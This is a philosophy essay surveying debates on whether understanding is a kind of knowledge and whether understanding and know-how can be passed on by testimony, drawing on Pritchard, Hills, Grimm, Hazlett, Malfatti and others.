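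The main opponents of Pritchard and Hills hold that understanding why something happened is knowing its cause, an idea that goes back at least to Aristotle. In *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) argued that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Many philosophers of science have thought so too, though they disagree about what one has to know. For Peter Lipton, a person who goes from knowing that something happened to understanding why gains more knowledge of the ordinary sort, not any "superknowledge".

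In *Understanding and Knowing*, Paulina Sliwa (2014) applies this view to the fire by rejecting an argument against it. The argument is that father and son both know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, so they have the same factual knowledge about why it burned down, and both know why. Only the father understands why, and the conclusion is that the difference between them can't be a difference in what they know. Sliwa grants that both know the wiring caused the fire, and that there is a difference between them, but denies that they have the same factual knowledge about why the house burned down.

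Before he heard about the wiring, the father knew that damaged cables can spark or overheat, and that people leave candles burning, fall asleep holding cigarettes, and set fire to their houses for the insurance money. So when he learns that the wiring caused the fire, he can rule out those other causes and wonder whether it was a fuse or a frayed cable. The son may learn only that nobody started the fire on purpose, and may still think that the television could have exploded. On Sliwa's account, the father has learned more facts than the son from the same sentence.

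She therefore thinks that the boy has some understanding of why the house burned down, though not much. If that seems too generous, she replies that it depends on how we fill in the story. If the boy has so little idea of what faulty wiring is that, for all he knows, it might mean a lightning strike, then he clearly doesn't understand why the house burned down. But then he doesn't know that faulty wiring caused the fire either, only that something grown-ups call "faulty wiring" did.

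This reply has less force against Carter and Pritchard's version, because their boy knows what faulty wiring is. But it is hard to know that without knowing that wires carry electricity and that something is wrong with these ones, and a boy who knows that much has begun to understand the fire. The more knowledge we add to the story to make sure he knows the cause, the less obvious it is that he understands nothing.

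Sliwa also has to explain why people can say, without apparent contradiction, "He knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why." She suggests that "he knows why" may sometimes mean only that he knows a certain sentence is true. Or the speaker may be setting a higher standard for "understand" than for "know" by contrasting the two words. She points out that anyone who accepts the remark would also accept that there is something about the fire he doesn't know. We should expect this if he lacks knowledge, but it is harder to explain if he has all the knowledge and lacks only a grasp of it.

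### Onions and other dependences

Grimm agrees that father and son differ in degree, but he gives a different account of what they know. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, he distinguishes two ways of knowing a necessary truth. A pupil may believe a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293, and a teacher that this is necessarily so, without seeing for herself that the sum couldn't have been anything else. Seeing this means grasping how the numbers are related, which is different from accepting a statement about them.

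Grimm thinks the same is true of causes. The boy might accept the officer's statement and be ready to repeat it to his friends. Or he might see that if the wires had been sound, the house would probably still be standing. He would then grasp how the fire depended on the wiring, which Grimm counts as understanding. The officer understands the fire better, because he can answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

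Grimm argues that the boy can understand why the fire happened without knowing what it was about the wiring that started it. When Grimm's eyes water as he chops an onion, he thinks he understands why: the onion is responsible, not the time of day or the colour of his shirt. A chemist could add that chopping releases certain sulphur compounds, and could predict that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect. Grimm says the chemist understands better, but he doesn't conclude that he understands nothing. If understanding required the chemistry, he asks why it wouldn't also require the underlying physics. People would then not understand most of what they ordinarily think they understand.

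This is a good reason not to demand the deepest explanation, but the onion example supports Grimm's view better than the fire does. Most people who cook have chopped many onions and carrots and seen for themselves which ones make their eyes water, whereas the boy has one report about one fire. If the officer had blamed a faulty "grommel", the boy could still have said that with a sound grommel there would have been no fire, simply by understanding the word "because". Grimm considers a similar worry, that the boy might be like a parrot. His answer, which brings him close to Sliwa's view, is that a boy who merely repeats the words may not believe the causal claim at all, and so may not know the cause.

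Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, calls Grimm's proposal ingenious but rejects it, and continues to treat understanding as an achievement. He thinks people sometimes know the cause without understanding, and sometimes understand without the relevant knowledge because their true beliefs are lucky.

Not everything that people understand has a cause in the usual sense. St Francis's kindness was part of his being a good man, not a cause of it. Socrates' death made Xanthippe a widow, but not through any physical process. Grimm therefore allows "cause" to cover any way in which one thing depends on another. Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, does the same, and his example is also a burning house. Someone asked why it burned might say that there was an explosion, that it was made of wood, or that its owner wanted the insurance money. The fire depended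 on all of these, and Greco thinks that to understand it fully is to know how it depended on each.

He is a little less willing than Sliwa to say that the boy understands. He requires understanding to be systematic, and says that someone who knows a single cause has understanding of a rather narrow scope, which may not yet be systematic. Understanding deepens as a person learns about more fundamental dependences, and broadens as she learns about more varied ones.

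### Intuition, theory and the order of explanation

Hazlett objects to how philosophers use the house fire example. They rely on intuition to say that the boy doesn't understand, because "understands" seems the wrong word when they imagine him. But to say that he knows why, they rely on a theory that knowing why the house burned down is just knowing that it burned down because of something. Hazlett thinks they should use the same method for both. The two verbs are as hard to separate by intuition here as they were for Ruth and her flat battery. To separate them by theory, we would need to compare the best theory of knowing why with the best theory of understanding why, and we can't tell from the example alone that those differ.

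The fire example is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that knowing why differs from understanding why, though this doesn't show that they are the same. Hills claims that ordinary people find it perfectly natural to say "you know why, but you don't understand why", and she could reply with that here. Hazlett says it would be interesting to test this claim.

Hazlett also disagrees with Hills about the abilities on her list. He accepts that people who understand have abilities like these, but he thinks the abilities result from understanding rather than constitute it. Someone can explain climate change, and predict what a new policy would do to it, *because* she understands why it is happening. People do often come to understand something by trying to explain it, which Hazlett compares to groping along the wall of a dark hotel room for the light switch. Once you have found the switch,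 you know where it is, so you can find it again. In the same way, explaining something once can lead to understanding, which then gives you the ability to explain it again.

Federica Malfatti's account of understanding would make sense of this order. In *On Understanding and Testimony* (2019), she suggests that to understand an event is to fit it in with what one already believes. A new fact can fail to fit because nothing one believes would have led one to expect it, because it conflicts with one's other beliefs, or because it has no connection with them. The boy seems unable to connect "faulty wiring" to anything else he believes about fires. That would explain why he can't use it to work anything out, and so why he lacks the abilities on Hills's list.

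An example probably can't settle whether Hazlett or Hills is right, because both expect the same people to have the abilities. But the answer matters to other arguments. If understanding consists partly of abilities, and people can't acquire abilities by being told things, then people can't pass on understanding by telling. Some philosophers have also concluded that understanding is a kind of know-how because it involves these abilities. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, accepts that understanding consists partly of abilities but denies that it is know-how. She argues that the abilities are not practical but the same sort of cognitive abilities that people use in ordinary factual knowledge. If she is right, understanding why a house burned down is not like knowing how to swim.

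### Structures, maps and whole subjects

Linda Zagzebski thinks that understanding "involves seeing the relation of parts to other parts", and perhaps to the whole, and that what people understand isn't a proposition. A person may represent what she understands with a map, a graph, a diagram or a three-dimensional model, alongside a set of statements or instead of one. An electrician who understands a house's wiring, for example, might find it much easier to draw the circuits than to describe them.

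Hazlett answers that Zagzebski uses "proposition" to mean something with the structure of a sentence. Philosophers more often use it for anything that can be true or false, and maps and pictures can convey such things. He knows what a house wren looks like, but couldn't describe one well enough to tell it from similar birds. He also knows exactly where Traverse City is in Michigan, but to tell you he would have to point to a spot on his hand, because that part of the state is shaped like a mitten. In both cases he knows that something is so, namely that wrens look like *this* or that the city is *there*.

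The reply seems right, since thinking in diagrams doesn't show that someone has anything other than factual knowledge. Greco, too, counts maps and models among the things people understand, while still treating understanding as knowledge. But the reply doesn't address Zagzebski's point about parts and wholes. A person might know every line on a wiring diagram and still not see that a break at one point would cut off power to the whole upper floor.

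That point is more convincing for large subjects than for single events. Hazlett imagines coming home to find a pillow in tatters and the dog chewing a scrap of it. You understand at once why the pillow is ruined, and you seem to need only the thought that the dog chewed it up. Understanding organic chemistry is quite different, since a student who has memorised many facts from a textbook may know a lot of chemistry but understand very little of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* treats understanding why something happened and understanding a whole subject as separate kinds of understanding.

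The two also seem to differ in how much error they allow. Someone who thinks an arsonist burned the house down, when the wiring caused the fire, doesn't understand why it burned down. But an expert can understand a subject despite having a few false beliefs about it. Catherine Elgin thinks that even a central belief can be false. In her view, a seven-year-old who believes that human beings descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, although strictly they and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor. She also thinks Copernicus understood the planets better than Ptolemy had, even though he was wrong to think that the earth's orbit is a circle.

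Other philosophers reply that scientists often use a simplification without believing it. A physicist who applies the ideal gas law knows that no real gas obeys it exactly, so she can use it without believing anything false. This reply doesn't cover Elgin's seven-year-old, who does believe that we descended from apes.

Hazlett suspects that the division between understanding why and understanding a thing is partly a matter of grammar. It would be odd to say that you understand the Comanche dominance of the Great Plains but not why or how the Comanche dominated them. He seems to be right about single events like this. But answering any one why-question wouldn't show that a person understood a subject like chemistry, so it would be risky to draw conclusions about chemistry from the case of the boy and the fire.

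### Where to draw the line

Some of this disagreement is about how to use the word "understand". A recent system of logic makes that part easier to see. In earlier work, Yu Wei had represented knowing why and understanding why roughly like this:

A person knows why *p* if she knows that a particular explanation explains *p*. She understands why *p* if she also knows why that explanation explains *p*.

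In the case of the fire, the faulty wiring explains why the house burned down. A second explanation, that a damaged wire gets hot enough to set fire to dry wood, covers why faulty wiring could burn a house down. The boy has one explanation and his father has both. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, replaces this two-way division with a scale. Level 1 is minimal understanding, which Wei equates with knowing why. Level 2 is everyday understanding, a scientist's understanding is higher up, and ideal understanding would mean reaching every level. The system can also express the claim that one person understands better than another why something is so.

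On this scale the boy is at level 1, his father is at level 2 and the electrician is higher. Sliwa and Grimm use the word "understanding" from level 1 upwards, while Pritchard and Hills use it only from level 2. The four could therefore agree about everything the boy knows and can do, and disagree only about the level at which the word starts to apply. In practice that level seems to vary with the setting. In Wei's example, a child says that the earth goes round the sun because of the sun's gravity. A primary-school teacher may say that the child understands, but a university lecturer might not say so of a student who gave the same answer.

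In *What's the Point of Understanding?*, Hannon (2019) argues that we use the idea of understanding why to pick out good explainers, which suggests why people might want a word with a higher threshold. The boy would be little help to a neighbour who wanted to know whether her own house was safe, so she would naturally say that he doesn't understand. This is a reason to use the word as Pritchard and Hills do, but it doesn't show that the boy's father has anything other than more knowledge.

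Wei's scale leaves that question open, because Wei doesn't say what makes one level more demanding than another. Suppose Campbell now tells his son that damaged wires get hot and that hot wires can set fire to wood, and the boy believes this too. He might still have three separate statements that he can repeat, and see no danger in the lamp cord under the rug. Telling him that the lamp cord is a similar case would give him a fourth statement. Ryle's pupil likewise accepted every premise the teacher offered and still couldn't draw the conclusion.

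Whatever we decide to call understanding, we can still ask whether someone could know every fact about the fire that the electrician knows and be unable to do what she can do with them. If so, Hills is right that understanding takes more than additional facts. Sliwa would probably say that a boy like this hasn't taken in what the statements mean, and so doesn't yet know the facts. But then knowing those facts requires some ability to reason with them, and much of what Hills calls understanding would be part of knowing.

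## Arguments over whether understanding can be passed on by telling

Campbell's son could believe everything the electrician says about the fire and still not see why the house burned down. Pessimists think his trouble reflects something general about understanding. As Hazlett states their view, nobody can transmit understanding by testimony the way they can transmit propositional knowledge. Pessimists can still allow that teachers help. Linda Zagzebski, a leading pessimist, says a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope the student will acquire it. But she denies that a teacher can simply give it to the student, as Gretchen gives you the news that the bakery is closed.

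Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, considers a version of the simple theory of how knowledge passes from speaker to hearer, applied to understanding. On this version, if a speaker understands a subject, and a hearer takes her word about it and has no good reason to doubt what she says, the hearer understands the subject too.

Philosophers have to invent people like Quinn, who would believe anything Kevin said, to cast doubt on the original theory, but ordinary examples from lectures are enough to refute the version for understanding. As an undergraduate, Gordon trusted her professor's account of Donald Davidson's theory of how mind and body are related, but she didn't understand the theory until she went home and drew several diagrams.

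The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a single fact against a whole subject. The original theory also assumes that the hearer believes the fact, which she can't do without the right concepts. A fairer question would be whether a person can know about one connection from someone's word without understanding it.

### The pupil and the proof

*Learning from Theaetetus* (Longworth, 2015) quotes an example of this kind from a 1987 paper by Burnyeat. Burnyeat wrote that every schoolboy is familiar with the difference between knowing that certain statements prove a theorem and seeing how they hang together. He said that seeing this "is something one can only do for oneself."

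Suppose a teacher tells a pupil that if you add up the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, the total is always a square number. So 1 + 3 is 4, 1 + 3 + 5 is 9, and so on. She gives him this proof:

1. A single dot is a square with one dot on each side.
2. To turn a square with *n* dots on each side into the next larger square, you add 2*n* + 1 dots.
3. 2*n* + 1 is always the next odd number in the series.
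4. So the total is always a square number.

The pupil trusts her. He believes each line, and he believes that together they prove the theorem, so he knows that they do. But he may have no idea why line 2 is true or what it has to do with the conclusion. If he drew a square of nine dots and tried to enlarge it, he would find that he needed seven more dots, with three along one side, three along the next and one in the corner. Once he saw that this works for a square of any size, he could probably also work out what the even numbers add up to, using rectangles instead of squares.

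Hazlett points out that nobody can believe something for you either, so having to understand things for yourself doesn't set understanding apart from knowledge. He is right, but Burnyeat's example doesn't depend on that difference. The pupil has done all that a hearer must do to learn from his teacher that these lines prove the theorem, but he still has to see how they prove it. Another pupil might picture the dots as the teacher spoke and see the connection at once. So the example shows that telling can provide knowledge of a connection without understanding of it, and leaves open whether telling can sometimes provide both.

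Burnyeat thought he had found this idea in Augustine, whose dialogue *De Magistro* argues that nobody learns from words. Nawar (2015) disagrees in *Augustine on the Varieties of Understanding*. Elsewhere, Augustine's examples of knowledge in the strict sense include "this seems white to me" and simple sums, which have little to do with explanation. Nawar thinks the dialogue is partly about infallible knowledge, which nobody can get from speakers who might be wrong. If so, Burnyeat misread Augustine, but the pupil is still a good example.

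### Five arguments for pessimism

Pessimists also need to say what understanding requires that telling fails to provide. Hazlett sets out five arguments that nobody can transmit understanding by telling. Each combines a premise about understanding with a premise about telling.

| Premise about understanding | Premise about telling |
|---|---|
| Understanding is an intellectual achievement | Nothing we get from another person's word is an intellectual achievement |
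| Understanding requires a feeling that things make sense | Nobody can transmit a feeling by telling |
| Understanding is a kind of intellectual ability | Nobody can transmit an ability by telling |
| Understanding is a kind of acquaintance | Nobody can transmit acquaintance by telling |
| Understanding is not propositional | Everything we get from another person's word is propositional |

Pessimists contrast understanding with knowledge of facts, so each argument also assumes that knowledge of facts lacks the feature that is supposed to make understanding hard to pass on. For example, if knowing a fact were also an achievement, the argument in the top row would rule out learning facts from other people.

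### Easy understanding

Pritchard holds that understanding involves an achievement that either overcomes a significant obstacle or takes significant ability. Hazlett's example of the chewed pillow is already a reason to doubt that all understanding is like this. Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, describes cases in which people easily gain understanding from someone else's words. If you ask how to play the video game Pong, a friend can tell you to move the paddle to hit the square. If you know roughly what a video game is, you understand how to play as soon as you understand the sentence.

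How easy something is to understand also depends on the hearer. In Boyd's main example, a baseball pitcher deliberately throws four balls wide, letting the batter walk to first base, because this batter is very good and the next one is poor. A runner on third base could score if the batter hits the ball well, and the pitcher's team needs only one more out to end the inning. A spectator who knows the game but not this tactic will understand as soon as someone tells her the reason, because she can "slot in" the new information among connections she already grasps. Someone who doesn't know what an out is will have to learn much more.

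A pessimist might answer that something grasped this easily isn't an achievement, and so isn't understanding. Boyd replies with Pritchard's own example of Tiger Woods, whose long putts are easy for him but are still achievements, because they come from skill that took him years to develop. Similarly, an experienced boxer may hear that fighting a left-hander is just like fighting a right-hander, except that she has to counter the left hand instead of the right. If she understands immediately, that is because of her years of training.

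Learning a fact from someone can also be hard. Malfatti discusses a story in which an angel tells Isaac Newton that gravity is not a force but an effect of the curvature of space-time. Newton trusts the angel completely, but he can't use the information because he doesn't have the concept of space-time. *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?* (Tanigawa, 2025) quotes a later paper in which Malfatti suggests that the achievement argument seems compelling because philosophers compare knowledge that is easy to acquire with understanding that is hard to acquire.

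These replies seem to show that the argument doesn't hold for every case of understanding. But Boyd accepts that when something is hard for the hearer to understand, the speaker may be able to provide only the groundwork, which is close to what Zagzebski said about teachers.

### Feelings, abilities and acquaintance

The argument from feeling is the weakest of the five. People often have an "a-ha!" moment when they come to understand something. Even if understanding always required that feeling, and telling couldn't transmit the feeling, telling might still transmit the understanding. Similarly, you need the concept of a bakery to know that the bakery is closed. Gretchen can't give you that concept just by telling you that the bakery is closed, but she can give you the knowledge. The feeling also seems to result from understanding rather than being part of it. Hazlett imagines pulling out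 of the driveway in an old car that lurches and strains, until you realise that the parking brake is on. You have the feeling because you have understood what is wrong. You may also understand something without having the feeling, as when you find the dog with the pillow.

The argument from ability needs more care, because people who understand something can clearly do things that others can't, such as the six things on Hills's list. The argument works only if understanding consists at least partly of these abilities, rather than just causing them. If Gretchen tells you that the bakery is closed, you can infer that it isn't open. She gave you the knowledge even though she didn't separately give you the ability to make that inference. If the abilities on Hills's list are likewise results of understanding, as Hazlett thinks, then the fact that nobody can transmit them by telling doesn't prevent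 understanding from being transmitted that way.

Even then, it might be possible to transmit them. Hills says that the control involved in understanding comes from practice, and Hazlett offers a counterexample from the chef Jacques Pépin, who explains how to test whether meat is done:

1. Touch your index finger lightly to your thumb, and press the muscle at the base of the thumb. Rare meat feels like that.
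2. Add your middle finger, so that both fingers touch the thumb, and press again. That is medium rare.
3. Add your ring finger for medium.
4. Add your little finger for well done.

Hazlett says you can now test a steak, and will manage it the first time, without having practised. If he is right, not every ability takes practice. But you already knew how to judge firmness by touch, and Pépin only told you what to compare the meat with. You also had to press your own hand to find out what "like that" meant. Like Boyd's boxer, you acquired a new ability from a few words because you already had most of what it required. The example is therefore a good reply to the claim that nobody can ever pass on an ability by telling, but it is little evidence about a hearer who has to acquire the whole ability from scratch.

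The argument from acquaintance recalls Plato's jurors, who had not seen the robbery. *Recovering Understanding* (Zagzebski 2001) describes understanding as a state of being "directly aware" of what one understands. No report can make you acquainted with the streets of Kinshasa if you have never been there. But as Hazlett says, we understand why historical events happened without having been present, and a parent can understand why there are no ice-cream bars left without having seen the children take them. It is also hard to say what being acquainted with natural selection would mean. People may be able to understand some things only by seeing them, and Hazlett suggests a system of play in basketball as an example. But people can know some facts only by seeing them too, so this doesn't distinguish understanding from knowledge.

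Burnyeat noticed a further problem with the idea that only eyewitnesses can know certain facts. Suppose a juror knows that the witness knows that the robber had a beard. Nobody can know something false, so the juror can infer that the robber had a beard, and then he knows it too. The same inference doesn't work for understanding. If Campbell's son knows that the electrician understands how the wiring caused the fire, he can infer that the wiring caused it, but he won't understand how. This difference supports Burnyeat's point about the pupil and the proof without depending on treating understanding as acquaintance.

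### Explaining, showing and telling stories

That leaves the argument that understanding is not propositional. Hazlett has already questioned its premise about understanding, using the examples of the wren and the map. He also questions the premise about telling. Pessimists usually have in mind a speaker who asserts something and a hearer who believes it, which Hazlett calls the "overly simple model of testimony". People also learn from one another in other ways:

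- **Showing:** Someone says "he danced like this" and does the dance.
- **Storytelling:** Someone describes a town as a series of driving directions, so that the listener pictures it as a driver would.
- **Explaining:** Alfred Hitchcock is said to have explained suspense with two bombs under two tables. If the bomb explodes, the audience is merely surprised, but if it doesn't, there is suspense.

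An explanation may also include questions from the speaker or the listener. For example, a listener might ask a father whether his daughter is an introvert or an extrovert. If he refuses to choose and says instead that she steals the show at dinner parties but finds them exhausting, the listener may understand her better than if he had picked one.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as telling. If only assertion counts, the teacher who draws the dots on the board isn't telling the pupil anything, and pessimism looks true but not very interesting. If everything a teacher does counts, hardly anyone would deny that telling can produce understanding. Gordon, for instance, thinks that a counsellor's questions can help a client understand, but she doesn't call this testimony.

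Hazlett suggests using three features of taking someone's word to decide whether telling can pass on understanding. The hearer would change her mind if the speaker turned out not to be credible. If someone asks her for the evidence, she is entitled to refer them to the speaker, and she is entitled to blame the speaker if she turns out to be wrong. He argues that understanding sometimes has all three features.

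Campbell's understanding of the fire seems to have these features. If the fire officer turns out to be an impostor, Campbell should stop thinking that the wiring was to blame. He can refer his insurers to the officer, and he can resent the officer if the fire was really arson. But Campbell may be relying on the officer only for the fact that the wiring was faulty and started the fire. If he can see for himself that a hot wire could set dry wood alight, he has no reason to give up that belief.

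The pupil who has seen how the dots fit together doesn't need his teacher's word. If she turned out to be a fraud, he would still have the proof and could defend it himself. Hazlett sets mathematical cases aside and accepts that the three features are missing when someone persuades us with an argument. So the clearer a connection is to the hearer, the less his grasp of it seems to depend on the speaker's word. This is probably the best reason to be a pessimist, although it also means the teacher's explanation succeeded.

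### A teacher who does not understand

Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, argues that a speaker can help others understand something she doesn't understand herself. The paper gives the example of Lilith, a science teacher whose school asks her to teach a seminar on climate change. Lilith reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, explains clearly how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and answers her students' questions, but she privately thinks that the warming is natural and will reverse itself.

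Malfatti distinguishes between understanding a theory and understanding what the theory is about. A historian can understand how the circles in Ptolemy's astronomy work without believing the theory or understanding the planets. Similarly, Lilith understands the theory of climate change but not climate change itself, because she rejects the explanation she teaches. Her students believe the explanation because they have no reason to think she is insincere. They have the explanation and believe it, so they understand climate change even though their teacher doesn't.

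One objection is that the scientists whose reports Lilith read do understand climate change, so she may simply be passing on their understanding. Tanigawa mentions an example that avoids this objection, in which a detective works out what happened from several witnesses, none of whom understands it. But the detective does much of the reasoning himself. In any case, examples like Lilith don't help optimists much against pessimists. The creationist teacher example already shows that hearers can get knowledge from a speaker who lacks it, and Gordon, a pessimist, had already suggested that a similar teacher would cast doubt on the idea that hearers can get understanding only from a speaker who has it.

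### Moral advice

Hills applies pessimism to ethics. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she allows that people can learn moral truths from others, but says that this is not usually a good way to acquire moral understanding. A child who takes an adult's word that lying is wrong may know that it is without understanding why. This might explain why it seems odd to adopt a moral view simply because someone else holds it. But her point applies best to advice given without explanation, since the adult could also talk to the child about what it is like to be deceived. Croce (2020), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, argues that philosophers should stop using claims about whether moral understanding can be transmitted to support their theories of what such understanding is.

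### What is left of pessimism

In a talk in July 2025, Tanigawa accepted that understanding can be easy and knowledge hard, but still defended pessimism by distinguishing two kinds of justification. A belief is objectively justified if it has a reliable link to the truth, and subjectively justified if it meets the believer's own standards for what is true. Someone who believes through reliable intuition that it will rain tomorrow knows that it will, Tanigawa says, but doesn't understand it, because nothing justifies the belief from his own point of view. In the same way, Campbell's word gives his son a reliable link to the truth about the fire, but not Campbell's own grounds for thinking that the wiring could have caused it.

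Campbell could tell his son those grounds. Tanigawa replies that whether this works depends on the boy's background knowledge and abilities, whereas objective justification passes to the hearer whenever the testimony succeeds. But the testimony's success also depends on the boy, because he must have the concepts he needs and be sensible about whom he trusts. Philosophers who think knowledge requires good reasons would also reject the example of the rain. So Tanigawa describes the boy's situation well, but he doesn't show that only understanding depends on what the hearer already knows and can do.

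He also doesn't object to saying that people transmit understanding, as long as "transmit" is used in a liberal sense. According to Tanigawa, *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?* (Malfatti, 2020) distinguishes a strict sense, in which all the credit belongs to the speaker, from a liberal one, in which the speaker's words need only play a large part. People would rarely transmit even facts in the strict sense, but they often transmit understanding in the liberal one.

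None of the five arguments shows that telling can never provide understanding. But Burnyeat is still right that a hearer can learn from someone's word that two things are connected without seeing how. The baseball fan sees the connection as soon as she hears the explanation, while the boy might need a drawing and several questions. As Grimm argues, though, hearers are sometimes unprepared for plain facts too.

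Malfatti's view of understanding as fitting things together helps explain why the gap is so common in schools. A student can usually add a fact to what she believes without changing much else, but to understand it she may have to give up another belief. In one of Malfatti's examples, a student believes that Louis XVI had absolute power and that an absolute king can't be tried in court. Her history teacher tells her that the king was beheaded because a court sentenced him to death. She believes the teacher and now knows why the king died, but she is more puzzled about the French Revolution than before.

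## Arguments over whether know-how can be passed on by telling

Hills points out that hardly anyone learns to swim or ride a bicycle from an explanation alone, so pessimism looks more plausible for know-how than for understanding. In *Know How to Transmit Knowledge?*, Poston (2016) uses this observation to argue against intellectualism. He compares two inferences. In the first, Bill knows how Barack Obama will govern and tells Hannah, so Hannah now knows this too. In the second, Bill knows how to ride a bicycle and tells Hannah how, so Hannah now knows how to ride one. The first inference seems fine, but the second doesn't, even if Hannah understands what Bill says and has every reason to trust him. Grimm makes the same contrast using a simpler fact, that Fordham is in the Bronx, which Raphael can learn just by hearing it from Xingming.

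Intellectualists think that knowing how to ride a bicycle is like knowing where Bill's bicycle is, which Bill can tell Hannah in a few words. Poston argues that if they were right, Bill should be able to pass on his know-how just as easily. Since Bill can't, Poston concludes that know-how must be something else. He claims only that know-how is generally harder to pass on, so one or two easy cases wouldn't refute him.

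Bill may have left something out, since few cyclists can say how they keep their balance. Carter and Pritchard's *Knowledge-How and Epistemic Value* (2015) has an example that avoids this problem. David, an expert guitarist, tells Roger exactly how to play his signature riff, including the finger movements and the use of the lever that bends the notes. Roger believes him, and may come to know that this is the way to play it. He still can't play it, and Carter and Pritchard deny that he knows how.

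### Riding now and riding after training

Cath, in *Intellectualism and Testimony*, who admits that he can't ride a bicycle, replies that Bill doesn't have the knowledge Hannah needs. He relies on Stanley's suggestion that knowing how to ride means knowing a way you could ride in your normal physical state, not just after training. Bill knows that about himself. But Hannah has never practised, so there is no way she could ride in her normal state, and nobody can know something false. Bill might tell her any of these things:

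- "This is how people ride." It is true, but it isn't about what Hannah can do.
- "You could ride like this after some training." This is also true, and she can learn it from him, but knowing it isn't know-how.
- "You could ride like this now." This is what she would need to know, but it is false.

Cath's account also explains why some know-how is easy to pass on. Suppose that to open a door you have to enter 4359 and pull the handle up. Hannah can press buttons and pull handles, so it is already true that she could open the door this way. Bill can know this and tell her, and then she knows how to open the door.

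Mary, Glick's swimmer who has lost her memory, is a harder case for the account. Someone tells her, truly, that she can swim this way now, and she believes it, but she would still drown. So a speaker can have the right fact and pass it on without giving the hearer know-how. Cath allows that intellectualists may need a practical manner of thinking for other reasons, and Mary's case seems to be one such reason. They could then explain Hannah's case the same way, by saying that she needs practice before she can think of riding as a rider does.

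In a later survey, *Social Epistemology and Knowing-How*, Cath says that on this account know-how is hard to *acquire* from what people say, but not necessarily hard to *transmit*. This distinction is enough to block Poston's argument, but it doesn't make learning to ride any easier for Hannah.

Stanley has also suggested that know-how is first-person knowledge about oneself, like Ruth's realisation that *her own* handbag is open. Many philosophers think people can't share such thoughts, because nobody else can think Ruth's "I" thoughts. This might explain why Bill can't pass on his know-how, but Poston argues that know-how and first-person knowledge differ in important ways. One difference may be that first-person knowledge can be very easy to get from other people. If a shop assistant tells Ruth "your bag is open", she knows at once that her own bag is open.

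### Facts that words don't convey

Intellectualists could also deny that facts are always easy to pass on. Cath mentions knowledge of what an experience is like. You can't learn what Vegemite tastes like from a description, but some philosophers think that knowing what it tastes like is knowing a fact. If they are right, know-how could be knowledge of facts even though it is hard to put into words.

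Cath calls this reply "dialectically tricky" and doesn't pursue it. One difficulty is that David Lewis, who used Vegemite as an example, concluded that knowing what an experience is like consists in having certain abilities. If Lewis is right, the Vegemite example helps Poston. What Hazlett knows about the look of a house wren is a safer example, since it is a fact he can't put into words and nobody would call it a skill. But he could convey it with one good photograph, whereas Hannah could watch Bill ride all afternoon and still be unable to ride.

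### The red house on Bond Street

We can learn things from a conversation without taking anyone's word for them. You might learn from a friend's hoarse voice that she has a cold, whatever she is talking about. Hawley (2010), in *Testimony and Knowing How*, asks whether people ever get know-how by taking someone's word. The hearer would have to accept what the speaker says as true, and her know-how would have to depend on the speaker's being trustworthy. Whether it can depend on this is uncertain, because an insincere speaker can also give someone an ability. If Tom told Ruth a way to start her car that he believed was useless, and it worked, she could still start the car.

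Readers disagree about what Hawley concluded. Habgood-Coote, in *Knowing-How, Showing, and Epistemic Norms*, takes her to argue that people can pick up know-how from what others tell them. Peet, in *Testimonial Knowledge-How*, says Hawley leaves this possible but doubts whether the apparent cases really involve taking a speaker's word.

Peet thinks know-how can be passed on by telling. In his main example, Sally is visiting a city and wants to see her favourite composer's house. She asks Mark, a passer-by who knows the house, and he tells her that it is the red one on Bond Street. Sally already knows how to get to Bond Street, so she now knows how to find the house. Peet argues that she has this know-how on Mark's word because it depends on whether she understands him, whether she accepts what he says, and whether he is reliable about it.

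The need for reliability is the hardest to establish. Suppose Mark has no idea where the composer lived and, to mislead Sally, names a pretty red house he once noticed. By luck, it is the right one. Sally would still get there, but Peet denies that she knows how to find the house. He supports this with an example adapted from John Gibbons. Bobby wants to blow up his uncle, and Alice gives him a bomb and tells him which button to press. A security satellite intercepts the signal, and its own signal sets off the bomb. Bobby seems to know how to blow up his uncle if Alice knew this would happen, but not if she expected the satellite to save the uncle, even though he presses the same button with the same result.

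Another objection is that Sally has learned only *where* the house is, as in Burnyeat's example of knowing how to find someone. Peet answers by imagining a city full of people who lie to tourists, in which Mark happens to be the only honest one. Peet argues that Sally doesn't know where the house is, because she could so easily have asked a liar, but that she still knows how to find it, so her know-how can't rest on knowing where it is.

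This defence works only if Sally's know-how disappears when Mark is right by luck but survives when she is lucky to have asked him. Peet takes the second claim from Carter and Pritchard, and admits that luck of this sort might sometimes rule out know-how. It is also odd to say that Sally knows how to find the house but doesn't know where it is. Peet's original example is more convincing than this defence of it, because after one sentence from Mark, Sally can go straight to a house she couldn't have found before.

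Carter and Pritchard would probably still say that she lacks know-how, because they hold that it has to come mainly from a person's own abilities. They describe a boy whose father tells him how to change a light bulb. They say the boy can now change one but doesn't know how to, because he is mostly relying on his father's word. This is hard to accept, and it fits poorly with the guitar riff example, which persuades people because Roger can't play the riff. If being able to do something on purpose after hearing how isn't enough for know-how, then Roger's clumsy fingers don't explain why he lacks it.

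### The fisherman and the cook

In Poston's own easy case, John is an expert fisherman who has heard of a knot called the Bimini Twist. Sam tells him how to tie it, and John can then do so. Poston says that Sam has given John only a fact about how one *ought* to tie the knot, and that John's general skill with knots lets him use that fact to tie it. Carter and Poston repeat this reply in a 2018 book and extend it to other cases in which a few words seem to be enough to pass on know-how.

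Peet answers with an example that uses an easier knot and a less experienced pupil. Bill has never tied a knot and barely knows what one is. Someone tells him to fold a piece of string over itself, pass the end under the loop and pull it tight. If he can follow each step and remember them all, he can tie an overhand knot, even though he had no skill with knots to apply.

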